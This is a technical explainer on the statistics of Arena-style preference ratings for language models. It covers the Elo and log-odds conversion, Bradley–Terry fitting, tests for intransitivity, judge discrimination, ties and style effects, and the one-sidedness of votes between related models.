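# Intransitivity and the limits of judges in preference ratings of language models

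## How votes become ratings

A preference rating gives each language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, a single number. The difference between two models' numbers predicts how often judges will prefer one model's answers to the other's. The best-known ratings come from Arena, a public voting site that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Developers cite its leaderboard, and buyers use it to choose models. Voters on Arena report only which answer they like better, so a 100-point lead does not by itself show how much more likely a model is to get a task right. Whether the votes also measure success at tasks depends partly on how Arena turns a vote into a number.

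### One vote on Arena

A visitor to Arena types their own prompt, and the site shows answers from two models side by side, labelled A and B. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. Arena added the last of these on 29 April 2023. Visitors who can't decide at once can continue the conversation with both models before voting, as the site's developers explain in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). In a demonstration that Chiang and colleagues prepared for a conference, answer A misread the question, answer B was correct and well organised, and the visitor clicked "B is better". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and Arena's *FAQ* rules out votes cast once the names are visible.

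The click records only the two model names, the button, the time, and some facts about the conversation, such as its language and the length of the answers. The visitor in the demonstration had two reasons to choose B, correctness and organisation, but nobody can tell from the record which of them decided the vote.

Arena removes votes from people whose voting looks arbitrary and from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard. Since 12 May 2026, the leaderboard has also counted votes from ordinary one-model chats that Arena converts into a comparison between two randomly drawn models. Arena uses votes from these chats only when the user picks one answer as better. It found that these voters leaned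 towards the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage when they came from the same organisation as the model used earlier in the chat, so it corrects for both effects. The converted chats also contain longer and harder prompts, so a rating from late 2026 is based on a somewhat different mix of prompts than one from 2024.

### From votes to scores

If judges prefer model A to model B in a share p of their votes, the odds of A over B are p/(1 − p). A win rate of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 1.10. Log-odds are zero for an even contest and change sign when the two models swap places.

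The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that one number per contestant explains all the win rates. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) states it in terms of positive strengths: the probability that judges prefer A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The odds are then simply the ratio of the strengths. Writing s for the logarithm of a strength gives the form that matters here:

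log-odds of A over B = s(A) − s(B)

This model is fitted by logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome by adding up effects on the log-odds scale. Each vote becomes a row in a table with one column per model. The row has +1 in A's column, −1 in B's and 0 elsewhere, and the outcome is 1 if A won and 0 if B won. The regression's coefficients are the scores, chosen to make the observed votes as probable as possible. At the best fit, each model's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. Predictions for individual pairings can still differ from the actual results, which matters when those results are inconsistent with one another.

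Arena does not show all pairs of models equally often, so Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing that pair. Arena also adds columns for length and formatting to the regression. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the site, counted each tie as half a win and half a loss.

The same post announced the change to Bradley–Terry. Until December 2023 the site used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after every game. This suits people, whose skill changes over time, but most language models stay fixed once released, so the order of the votes should not matter. LMSYS dropped the game-by-game updating and kept the Elo scale.

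### What 400 points mean

On that scale a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Arena's first post, in 2023, gave the formula as a logistic curve with base 10:

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

One unit of natural log-odds therefore equals 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 174 points. The last column of the table shows what the win rates would be if 400 points equaled one unit of natural log-odds instead.

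| Gap in Elo points | Odds | Log-odds | Win rate | Win rate on the mistaken reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.12 | 0.12 | 52.9% | 51.2% |
| 100 | 1.78 | 0.58 | 64.0% | 56.2% |
| 200 | 3.16 | 1.15 | 76.0% | 62.2% |
| 400 | 10 | 2.30 | 90.9% | 73.1% |

The mistaken reading comes from *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024), a post on Arena's own blog. The post writes the model with an ordinary sigmoid and adds that Arena normally reports the coefficients "after multiplying them by 400 and adding 1000". If the coefficients are in natural log-odds, a 400-point difference multiplies the odds by only 2.7.

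*Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), a tutorial, reproduces the function from Arena's notebook. The function's table of votes contains plus and minus the natural logarithm of 10 rather than +1 and −1, a detail the blog post leaves out. A difference of one between two coefficients therefore multiplies the odds by ten. The function then multiplies the coefficients by 400.

LMArena has since replaced that code with a package called Arena-Rank. Its announcement gives no constant, but it is safe to assume that the constant has not changed, because the sample output on the page for LMArena's *Arena-Rank* fits 174 points per unit of natural log-odds (400 per factor of ten in the odds) much better than 400 per unit. After n fairly even battles, the standard error of a score is about 2/√n in natural log-odds. The top model in the sample, Gemini 2.5 Pro, has a standard error of 3.3 points,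 which corresponds to about 11,000 battles at 174 points per unit and 59,000 at 400. Across the ten models in the output, 400 points per unit would require about 410,000 appearances, or perhaps 265,000 after allowing for ties, which make the standard errors smaller. The dataset holds roughly 140,000 votes, hence 280,000 appearances, spread over some fifty models, so even the lower figure would leave almost nothing for the other forty. At 174 points per unit, the ten models need fewer than 80,000 appearances.

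Converting rating gaps to odds with base e instead of base 10 divides every log-odds gap by 2.3. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) observed that only 50 points separated the top fifty models on Arena's site in May 2026, and inferred that the first would beat the fiftieth with probability 0.53. But they also equate 400 points with odds of about ten to one, which makes the probability 0.57. Both probabilities are close to 0.5, but the correct one is more than twice as far from it.

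The damage is worse when someone compares ratings with task success. A model's task-success log-odds are the log-odds that it solves a task with a checkable result, such as a program that must pass a set of tests. Suppose one model solves 80% of such tasks and another solves 60%. Their odds of success are 4 and 1.5, and their log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, so the gap is 0.98, or 170 Elo points. If Arena also put these models 170 points apart, the two gaps would agree, although whether votes should agree with task success depends on further conditions about tasks and judges. A reader who divided 170 by 400 would get 0.43 and conclude that voters see less than half the real difference. That reader would be reporting compression, a preference rating gap smaller than the gap in task-success log-odds, when only the unit had changed. Anyone who finds compression by a factor near 2.3 should check the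 conversion before looking for a cause in the voters. Researchers who fit ratings in natural log-odds can avoid the problem by multiplying them by 400/ln 10, as *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) does.

### The product rule

Ratings in the correct unit are useful only if one number per model can describe the votes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rating gap from A to C is the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. The odds of A beating C must therefore equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C (the product rule).

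Some real votes fit this rule closely. In the win rates that Chiang and colleagues published from early Arena data, GPT-4 Turbo beat an older version of GPT-4 in 68% of battles, and that older version beat Claude 2.1 in 59%. The odds are 2.13 and 1.44, and their product, 3.06, implies that GPT-4 Turbo should beat Claude 2.1 in 75% of battles. It won 76%. Each of the three pairs had more than 2,000 battles.

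Intransitivity is any failure of this rule. Its severe form is a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and no ranking can represent one. If each of the three wins 60% of its battles against the next, the regression gives all of them the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, so the ratings don't show preferences that are real and repeatable. Apparent cycles also arise by chance. In the same early data, Claude 2.1 beat Mixtral 52% of the time, Mixtral beat GPT-3.5 Turbo 51% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo beat Claude 2.1 51% of the time. With between 351 and 869 battles per pair, each share has a standard error of about two or three percentage points, so this cycle is not evidence of real intransitivity.

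In the milder grade, the order is consistent but the sizes of the gaps do not add up. If judges prefer A to B in 75% of votes and B to C in 75%, the product rule predicts that they will prefer A to C in 90%. Suppose they do so in only 80%. The ranking is still clear, but no three scores reproduce all three win rates. With equally many votes on each pair, the regression gives gaps of 149 points between neighbours and 298 between A and C, while calculating each gap from that pair's votes alone would give 191 and 241. The fit has compressed the short gaps and stretched the long one, and a different weighting of the pairs would have produced different numbers. If A beat C in only 70% of votes, less often than it beat B, the failure would be more serious, though still not a cycle. The milder grade is harmless for someone who wants only a ranking, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants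 to interpret the size of a gap.

Such failures can occur even when every voter is consistent. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) points out that when models differ in strength from one category of prompt to another, a single set of Bradley–Terry scores need not reproduce the pooled win rates, even if the Bradley–Terry model holds perfectly within each category. For example, half the prompts might ask for code and half for prose. On code, judges favour A over B and B over C, each by 9 to 1; on prose, all three are equal. Across all prompts, A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, so by the product rule A should beat C 84% of the time. A actually wins 74%, because even winning every coding vote would bring it only to 75%. If B's advantage over C were in prose instead, A would beat C 90% of the time, and the product rule's figure would be too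 low.

The confidence interval beside each published score measures how precisely Arena has estimated the best-fitting score, not how well the Bradley–Terry model fits the votes. Chiang and colleagues chose a method that yields valid intervals even when the model is wrong, so with enough votes an interval can be narrow even if the scores fit badly.

### Independence from the judge

Treating a rating gap as a fact about two models also assumes that the gap would be the same whoever judged the answers. The judge can be a language model. A researcher shows it the prompt and both answers, asks which is better, and feeds its verdicts into the same regression. According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena began doing something similar on 30 July 2026, when it started ranking models with reward models, which are trained to predict preferences, in this case those of Arena's users.

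Judges differ in discrimination, which is how steeply their log-odds of preferring the better answer rise with the true difference between the answers. For example, an attentive panel might prefer the better of two models by 3 to 1, which puts the models 191 points apart, while a hurried panel prefers it by only 3 to 2 on the same answers, which puts them 70 points apart. If the hurried panel's log-odds shrink by the same factor for every pair of models, its votes obey the product rule just as well as the attentive panel's. A test for intransitivity therefore cannot detect this compression, and votes that pass the test may still give rating gaps in units specific to the people who voted. For this reason, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits separate ratings for each evaluator and warns against subtracting ratings from different arenas.

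Judges can also disagree about which model is better. Moondra and colleagues fitted separate rankings to Arena votes in different languages, and found that Grok-4, which was in the top five of 52 models overall, came last in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages. Some of their rankings use as few as fifty votes, too few to rank 52 models reliably, so some of the disagreement between groups must be noise.

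The evidence on changes over time is more reassuring. Chen and colleagues followed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters chose this option more often over time, and later arrivals chose it more often than earlier ones. Over 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of decisive votes did not change. Voters became harder to please but, on average, no better or worse at telling the two models apart. This supports comparing gaps between models from different months of that year, but it does not show how much of the true difference voters detected.

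## When a rating gap would equal a gap in task success

If voters detected all of a true difference in task success, the rating gap would equal that difference. Comparing real votes with this ideal case helps show how much voters detect. They depart from it in several ways, most of which shrink the rating gap, though a few enlarge it.

### A judge who checks the answers

Suppose models A and B attempt a task with a checkable result and succeed independently, A with probability p and B with probability q. The judge checks both answers. If exactly one is correct, the judge casts a decisive vote, naming that answer as better. If both are correct or both are wrong, the judge declares a tie.

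A wins when A succeeds and B fails, which has probability p(1 − q). B wins with probability q(1 − p). Among decisive votes, therefore:

odds of A over B = p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))

This is A's odds of success, p/(1 − p), divided by B's, q/(1 − q). Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

log-odds of A over B = log-odds that A succeeds − log-odds that B succeeds

The result is the Bradley–Terry model, in which each language model's score is its log-odds of succeeding at the task. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* derives the same formula from a sudden-death shoot-out, in which two teams keep playing rounds until one scores and the other misses. Playing another round after each tie has the same effect as leaving the ties out.

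If p = 0.99 and q = 0.90, the odds of success are 99 and 9, so A's odds over B are 11 to 1, a gap of 2.40 in log-odds or 417 Elo points. Few votes are decisive, however, because A alone is correct on 9.9% of tasks and B alone on 0.9%, and the other 89.2% are ties. A thousand tasks would yield about 108 decisive votes, only nine of them for B, so the estimated gap would have a standard error of about 60 points.

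### Tasks of different difficulty

Real tasks are not all equally hard. The result survives if each model's log-odds of success equal its ability minus the task's difficulty, an assumption that psychologists call the Rasch model and use for scoring tests. Write a and b for the two abilities and d for the difficulty. Then

probability that only A succeeds = e^(a − d) / [(1 + e^(a − d))(1 + e^(b − d))]

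and the probability that only B succeeds is the same with e^(b − d) on top. Dividing one by the other leaves e^(a − b). Difficulty affects how often a vote is decisive, but it has no effect on the odds when one is. Since every task gives the same odds, so do all the decisive votes together, whatever the mix of tasks.

Andrich published this link in 1978 in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*. His subjects agreed or disagreed with statements so that the statements could be placed on a scale. A subject who responds to two statements in the same way reveals no difference between them, so Andrich kept only the pairs with different responses, and the subject's own position cancelled out. The algebra is the same when models replace statements and tasks replace subjects. *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (2024) applies the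 link by turning test responses into pairwise comparisons and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to them. Someone with benchmark results could likewise pair the models on each task, keep the pairs in which only one succeeded, and obtain ratings directly comparable with those of a perfect checker.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a blog post, offers a reason why language models might follow the Rasch form. It assumes that a model draws some number of random values, more if it is more able, and that a task draws more if it is longer. The model succeeds if its highest value beats the task's highest. Its log-odds of success are then the logarithm of its number of draws minus the logarithm of the task's. If a task's number of draws is proportional to its duration, the log-odds should fall by one for each unit of log duration, for every model. In data from METR, an organisation that evaluates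 AI models, the fitted slopes for 14 language models run from 0.71 to 1.13.

That is fairly close, but because the slopes are unequal, the gap between two models depends on the task. On the post's fitted curves, Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads o1 by 1.4 in log-odds on one-minute tasks and by only 0.3 on one-hour tasks. Such a pair has no single ability gap, so a rating would depend on the mix of tasks even if the judge were perfect.

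A more common mistake is to convert two models' overall benchmark success rates to log-odds and treat the difference as the ability gap, when it is usually smaller. *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) gives an example about treatment effects that applies directly here. On the harder half of the tasks, A solves 38% and B solves 18%. On the easier half, A solves 82% and B solves 62%. The gap on each half is 1.0 in log-odds, or 174 rating points. Overall, A solves 60% and B solves 40%, which is a gap of 0.79, or 137 points. Ratings based on a perfect checker's decisive votes would still differ by 174 points.

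Remiro-Azócar (2022), in *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis*, proves the general rule that if the gap in log-odds is the same in every group but the groups have different base rates, the log-odds gap between the overall rates is closer to zero. How much closer depends on how widely the base rates vary. Two benchmarks can therefore give different gaps for the same two models, and a preference rating gap can exceed a benchmark gap without any error by the judge. Comparing rating gaps with overall success rates thus tends to understate how much the votes compress the gap.

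The models must also succeed independently of each other on tasks of the same difficulty. Suppose A and B have similar training and tend to fail on the same tasks. Their success rates are still 99% and 90%, but both succeed on 89.5% of tasks instead of 89.1%. A alone then succeeds on 9.5% and B alone on 0.5%, so the odds rise from 11 to 19 and the rating gap from 417 points to 511. If A solved everything that B solved, B would never win a decisive vote and the gap would have no upper limit.

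### Ties and mistaken judges

The next table uses the same independent models, with success rates of 99% and 90%, and varies only how ties are treated and how accurate the judge is.

| Judge | Ties | A's share of the vote | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always finds the single correct answer | Left out | 91.7% | 417 points |
| Always finds it | Half a win each | 54.5% | 31 points |
| Finds it 75% of the time | Left out | 70.8% | 154 points |
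| Finds it 75% of the time | Split by coin | 52.3% | 16 points |

Counting ties as half a win causes the most distortion here. LMSYS did this in 2023, and *SciArena* (2025), a voting site for answers based on scientific literature, does the equivalent by duplicating every vote and giving half of the tied copies to each model. Under this rule, A's share of the vote is 1/2 + (p − q)/2, so the rating gap depends only on the difference between the success rates, in this case nine percentage points. Two models that solve 55% and 46% of tasks would also be 31 points apart. Their true gap is 63 points, so the rule shrinks it by a factor of two. At 99% and 90% the factor is 13. The rule therefore shrinks some gaps more than others, and the effect is greatest where both models nearly always succeed.

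Leaving ties out fixes this only if judges declare a tie whenever both answers are right or both are wrong. If two models each solve a task with probability p, exactly one of them is correct with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. A perfect checker would therefore declare a tie in at least half of all battles between equally able models. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), only 20.4% of 1.37 million Arena comparisons up to September 2024 were ties. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Arena's models differ in ability and many of its prompts have no single right answer. Even so, voters probably often pick a winner when both answers are right or both are wrong.

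The last row of the table describes such a voter. When correctness doesn't separate the answers, the voter in effect picks one at random, so every vote is decisive and there are no ties to discard. A model of ties fitted to real votes makes better use of the ties that voters declare, but it can't identify which decisive votes were guesses.

The loss in the third row comes from the judge's errors, not from ties. A judge who picks the correct answer 75% of the time when only one is correct can't produce odds above 3 to 1, so the rating gap between two models can't exceed 191 points, however large the true gap is. Small gaps shrink by about half and large ones by much more. The product rule also fails. If A leads B by a true gap of 417 points, and B leads a third model, C, by the same amount, this judge's odds are 2.43 for A over B and 2.43 for B over C. The product of these odds is 5.9, but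 the judge's actual odds for A over C are 2.9.

### Averaging over unlike prompts

Pooling votes across different kinds of prompt also shrinks a rating gap when one model's lead varies between them. Suppose A wins 90% of the votes on coding prompts and 50% on prose prompts, with equal numbers of each. Overall it wins 70%, a rating gap of 147 points. The log-odds for the two kinds of prompt correspond to gaps of 382 and 0 points, which average 191. The pooled gap is smaller because win rates flatten out near 100%. The first 191 points of lead add 25 percentage points to A's win rate, while the next 191 add only 15.

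If A leads on every kind of prompt, pooling always compresses the rating gap in this way. If A leads on some kinds and trails on others, the result is less predictable. Suppose A wins 60% of the votes on 90% of prompts and 1% of the votes on the rest. Its pooled win rate is 54%, which puts it 29 points ahead, but averaging its log-odds across prompts puts it 16 points behind.

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to predict a separate set of Bradley–Terry scores for each prompt, then tested the predictions on 41,507 Arena votes among 34 models. The ordinary leaderboard predicted the votes somewhat better than a constant guess did, and prompt-specific scores improved on the leaderboard by several times as much. By the paper's estimates, OpenAI's o1-mini was substantially better than GPT-4o at arithmetic and substantially worse at writing a suspenseful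 horror story. Averaging over different kinds of prompts must therefore have a real effect on Arena's ratings, although these results do not give its size in points.

### Discrimination: a change of unit or a bent scale

The mistaken judge in the table errs equally often whether the models are close or far apart. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, argue that this kind of error suits careless or hostile crowd workers better than language-model judges, which differ mainly in how well they can resolve fine differences in quality. They write each judge's discrimination as a multiplier:

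log-odds that the judge prefers A to B = discrimination × (A's score − B's score)

If discrimination is the same for every pair, as it was for the hurried panel described earlier, the ratios between rating gaps stay the same and only the unit changes. Andrich treats such a constant factor as an arbitrary unit that can be absorbed into the scale values. In *am-ELO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) treat the constant in the Elo formula as a discrimination too, and replace it with a separate number for each annotator.

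Votes can't determine the unit of the scores. Xu and colleagues prove that doubling every score while halving every judge's discrimination leaves all the vote probabilities unchanged, so they set the unit by convention, requiring the discriminations to multiply to one. Liu and colleagues require them to add up to one. With either convention, we can estimate whether one judge is twice as discriminating as another, but not whether both miss half of the true difference. Xu and colleagues also caution that their discrimination parameter measures a judge's sensitivity to the ranking their method infers, which may not match objective correctness.

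Pooling judges with different discriminations can distort the ratings as well as change their unit. Suppose half of the voters check answers perfectly and the other half guess. Each half obeys the product rule on its own, but their pooled votes behave exactly like those of the judge who is right 75% of the time, with the same ceiling of 191 points. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which ignores such differences, gave confidence intervals that narrowed around a biased estimate as votes accumulated, so they missed the true scores more often.

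Discrimination can also vary between pairs of models, because some differences are easier to see. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. Both produce votes near 50–50, so the Bradley–Terry model treats both as small gaps.

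Xing shows that the resulting distortion can reverse a ranking. Suppose A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Judges find the difference between B and C easy to see and the other two differences hard, so B beats C in 88% of votes while A beats B and C in only 60% each. The majority is correct for every pair. But if each pair gets the same number of votes, B wins more votes in total than A, and the regression ranks B first. These votes violate the product rule, so a test for intransitivity could reveal the problem.

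Such a test would not detect a more orderly kind of variation. Suppose four models are spaced 200 points apart in ability, and voters detect all of the lowest step, half of the middle one and a quarter of the top one, perhaps because stronger models make subtler mistakes. If the detected steps add up, the ratings are 0, 200, 300 and 350. The strongest model leads the third-strongest by 150 points, the sum of the 50-point and 100-point gaps between them, so the product rule holds and the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. Yet a 50-point gap at the top represents the same difference in ability as a 200-point gap at the bottom, so no single conversion factor can correct the scale. Finding out whether discrimination really falls in this way requires measurements beyond the votes.

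### Adding style

Judges also respond to features that need not be related to correctness, such as length and formatting. The simplest way to represent this is to add a style term to the log-odds, positive when style favours A and negative when it favours B. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds several such terms to the Bradley–Terry model, for an answer's position, its length and a judge's affinity for a particular model.

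Unlike low discrimination, a style term can move a rating gap in either direction. For the earlier models A and B, with success rates of 99% and 90%, a discrimination of 0.5 reduces the gap from 2.40 to 1.20, or 208 points. A style term of 0.5 in B's favour cuts it further to 122 points, and one of 1.5 puts B ahead by 52. If the style term favours A by 1.5, the gap becomes 469 points, larger than the true 417 even though the judges detect only half of the real difference. A style term of 1.2 in A's favour would give exactly 417, so a rating gap that matches the gap in task success doesn't prove that judges see the whole difference.

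If each model has a fixed style, the term for any pair is the difference between two numbers, and the Bradley–Terry scores can include it. Xing notes that a liking for familiar formats or concise answers could work this way. The votes would satisfy the product rule exactly, but the ranking would still be wrong for any pair in which the difference in style outweighed the difference in quality that the judges noticed.

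Style that varies from prompt to prompt can also shrink a rating gap. Suppose A leads B by 200 points when their answers have equal style, and the style term is +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half. Neither model has a stylistic advantage on average, but A's overall win rate falls from 76% to 72%, which corresponds to a 161-point lead. This is Remiro-Azócar's result with style in place of the base rate. Adding style to the regression would restore the 200-point lead. Style control, which estimates scores with length and formatting held fixed, can therefore widen gaps even between models that gained nothing from style.

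Style control also changes what a published rating gap means. *RSI Arena* (2026), a study that rates models by Arena's method, reports that style control has been the default on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. In that study's own style-controlled ratings, a gap predicts how often the higher-rated model will win when the two answers do not differ in style. The raw win rate may be higher or lower than that.

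### The working equation

Xing combines the parts in one equation, with a general term for defaults such as order and format. With style in that place, it reads:

preference log-odds of A over B = discrimination × (ability of A − ability of B) + style term

Ability here is measured in log-odds of task success. For a perfect checker with ties excluded, discrimination is 1 and the style term is 0, which gives the ideal case. Both may differ between pairs of models, and votes alone can't separate them. Xing proves that for any assumed abilities and discriminations, some set of style terms reproduces the observed vote shares exactly. Estimating the parts requires outside information, such as the length and formatting of the answers, or tasks with known correct answers.

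## Testing human votes for intransitivity

If discrimination or style effects vary across pairs of models, the votes will usually break the product rule. Testing for this requires only a table of wins and losses for each pair, so it is a sensible first step with any set of preference ratings.

### The cycle test

Xing computes each pair's log-odds from its decisive votes, after adding half a win to each side so that the log-odds stay finite even when one model won every vote. Xing then takes a loop of models, such as A to B to C and back to A, and adds up the log-odds of each model over the next. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, each model's score is added once and subtracted once, so the total is zero. Xing also proves the converse, that if every loop adds up to zero, some set of scores reproduces the log-odds of every pair exactly.

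Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, B beats C in 60%, and A beats C in only 45%. The first two results put A 70.4 Elo points ahead of B and B 70.4 ahead of C, so A should lead C by 141. In their direct votes, however, C leads A by 34.9. The leads around the loop add up to 70.4 + 70.4 + 34.9 = 175.7 points.

No scores can reproduce these results, but least squares finds the scores that come closest by minimising the sum of the squared differences between the score gaps and the vote gaps. In a single triangle with equal weights, it subtracts a third of the loop's total, 58.6 points, from each pair's gap.

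| Pair | Share of votes | Gap in the votes | Gap in the fitted scores | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 70.4 | 11.9 | 58.6 |
| B over C | 60% | 70.4 | 11.9 | 58.6 |
| C over A | 55% | 34.9 | −23.7 | 58.6 |

The fitted scores put A about 24 points ahead of C, although C leads A by 35 points in the votes. The other two leads shrink from 70 points each to 12. A Bradley–Terry regression on equal numbers of votes gives A almost the same lead over C, 23 points. The cyclic remainder is the part of the gaps that no scores can represent, here an equal advantage for each model over the next one in the loop. Summed over the three pairs, the squared gaps in the votes equal the squared fitted gaps plus the squared remainders. The remainder's share of this total, 92% in this example, therefore measures how badly one score per model describes the votes.

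The fitted gaps also depend on the weights. If A and C had met eight times as often as the other pairs and every vote counted equally, the fit would put C about 25 points ahead of A, with B between them, even with the same win rates. Arena's weighting prevents this distortion by making up for uneven pairing. But weighting all pairs equally is only a convention, and no choice of weights makes cyclic votes fit a single scale.

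Chance alone keeps loops from adding up to exactly zero. With 100 votes on each pair, the standard error is about 61 points, so the total of 175.7 is nearly three standard errors from zero. With 20 votes on each pair, the standard error is 137, and the same percentages would be weak evidence of intransitivity. The apparent cycle among Claude 2.1, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo in the early Arena data adds up to 28 points, about one standard error.

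With many models the loops overlap, and noise always makes the cyclic share larger than zero, so the fairest comparison is with simulated votes. The analyst fits Bradley–Terry scores to the real votes, uses the predicted win rates to generate as many artificial votes on each pair as in the real data, and computes their cyclic share. Repeating the simulation a few thousand times shows what shares sampling noise produces when the product rule holds. A real share larger than nearly all of these is evidence of intransitivity.

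### Cycles in Arena votes

Tables of win rates often contain cycles. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) found one in Arena's votes on questions about images, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. They found another in Arena's votes on image generators, with win rates of 52%, 52% and 51%. They did not test whether noise could explain either cycle. The second adds up to 35 points, and a total of that size would need about 1,200 votes on each pair to be two standard errors from zero. For an early set of Arena conversations, they required only one vote per pair. Still, in all seven of their datasets, one model beat each of the others, so none of these cycles affected first place.

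Xing compared Arena votes with simulated noise, using 57,477 battles among 64 models. Xing left out ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest group of models connected by the remaining pairs. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Scores for 32 models can match 31 of the 74 log-odds exactly, which leaves 43 independent loops around which the log-odds may not sum to zero.

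The cyclic remainder made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds, weighted by votes. In 2,000 simulations of noise alone, this share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in 5% of runs. The probability that noise would produce a share of at least 4.2% was 0.008. A likelihood-ratio test comparing the Bradley–Terry fit with a separate win rate for each pair gave a p-value of 0.007.

The strength of the result depends on the analysis. With a minimum of 200 votes per pair the probability is again 0.008, but with a minimum of 50 it rises to 0.046. Counting ties as half a win raises it to 0.06, and the excess is no longer significant if sparsely compared pairs are also included. Coding prompts had the largest excess, with a cyclic share of 8.1% against 4.5% from noise, but the probability of noise producing that excess was 0.088. Mathematical prompts had no excess. The simulations also treat votes as independent,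 although one person may cast many. Arena votes therefore probably break the product rule, but most of the 4.2% is noise, and this test does little to identify which pairs are responsible.

### Votes between related models

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for failures in comparisons between closely related models, where theories of choice predict them. They used 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. For example, the large version of Meta's Llama 3, called 70B, won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive battles against the small version, called 8B. The two models' results against the same other opponents imply that 70B should have won only 60.3%. These win rates correspond to gaps of 105 and 73 Elo points.

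To measure this across all pairs, Bakshi and colleagues labelled each pair by how closely the models were related, before using any votes, and added a multiplier to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds of A over B = multiplier × (A's score − B's score)

This is the discrimination equation with one multiplier for each kind of pair. The multiplier is fixed at 1 for unrelated models, so a value above 1 means that votes between related models are more one-sided than the scores predict. The main analysis leaves out ties and covers 2,650 pairs with at least 50 decisive votes each.

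| Relation | Pairs | Multiplier, 2023–24 | 95% interval | Direct gap per unit of implied gap | Multiplier, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.28 | 1.24 |
| Sizes in one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Same lab, other generation | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| Unrelated | 2,465 | 1 (fixed) | | 0.99 | 1 (fixed) |

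The fifth column comes from a check that does not use the fitted scores. For each pair of models with at least three shared opponents, Bakshi and colleagues compared the log-odds in direct votes with the log-odds implied by the two models' results against those opponents. The two estimates use separate votes and should agree on average if the product rule holds. They do agree for unrelated models, with a slope of 0.99. For related models, the direct gap is larger than the implied one, and the difference grows the more closely the models are related.

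Bakshi and colleagues explain this by correlated noise. Each model's appeal in a given battle is its score plus some luck, such as a prompt that suits its training or a voter who likes its manner. Close relatives share much of this luck, so it cancels when they meet, and the small difference in quality between them decides more of the votes. Against an unrelated opponent the luck does not cancel. If the noise of two relatives has correlation ρ and that of unrelated models has correlation ρ₀, then

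multiplier = √((1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ))

With ρ₀ = 0, a multiplier of 1.37 requires a correlation of 0.47 between versions of one model. If unrelated models share some luck, so that ρ₀ = 0.3, the required correlation rises to 0.63. The formula is exact for normally distributed noise and approximate for the Bradley–Terry model.

Voters also declare more ties between related models. Ties make up 44% of votes between versions and 43% between sizes, compared with 35% between unrelated models. So voters tend either to see no difference between near-copies or to agree on which is better. The size of the effect therefore depends on how the analysis treats ties. In a statistical model that keeps every tie, the multiplier for versions falls from 1.37 to 1.21, while those for sizes and same-lab models hardly change. If each tie counts as half a win, the three multipliers fall to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.

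Arena shows a new model frequently after launch, often against its predecessor, and its voters change over time. This could produce a similar pattern, but the multipliers are still 1.36, 1.23 and 1.13 when each model has a separate score for every week. Unrelated models that arrived within 14 days of each other have a multiplier of 0.99, so a shared launch date does not create the effect. Reweighting each pair's votes to the prompt mix of unrelated pairs leaves the multipliers almost unchanged, so a shift in the mix of prompts does not explain the effect either.

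The evidence from the 2025 dataset, which has 53 newer models and about a thirteenth as many votes, is weaker. Taken together, its three multipliers differ from 1 by more than chance would explain (p = 0.004), but on a slightly stricter selection of pairs, each multiplier's interval reaches or nearly reaches 1. The 2025 results are compatible with the earlier ones but too imprecise to confirm their size.

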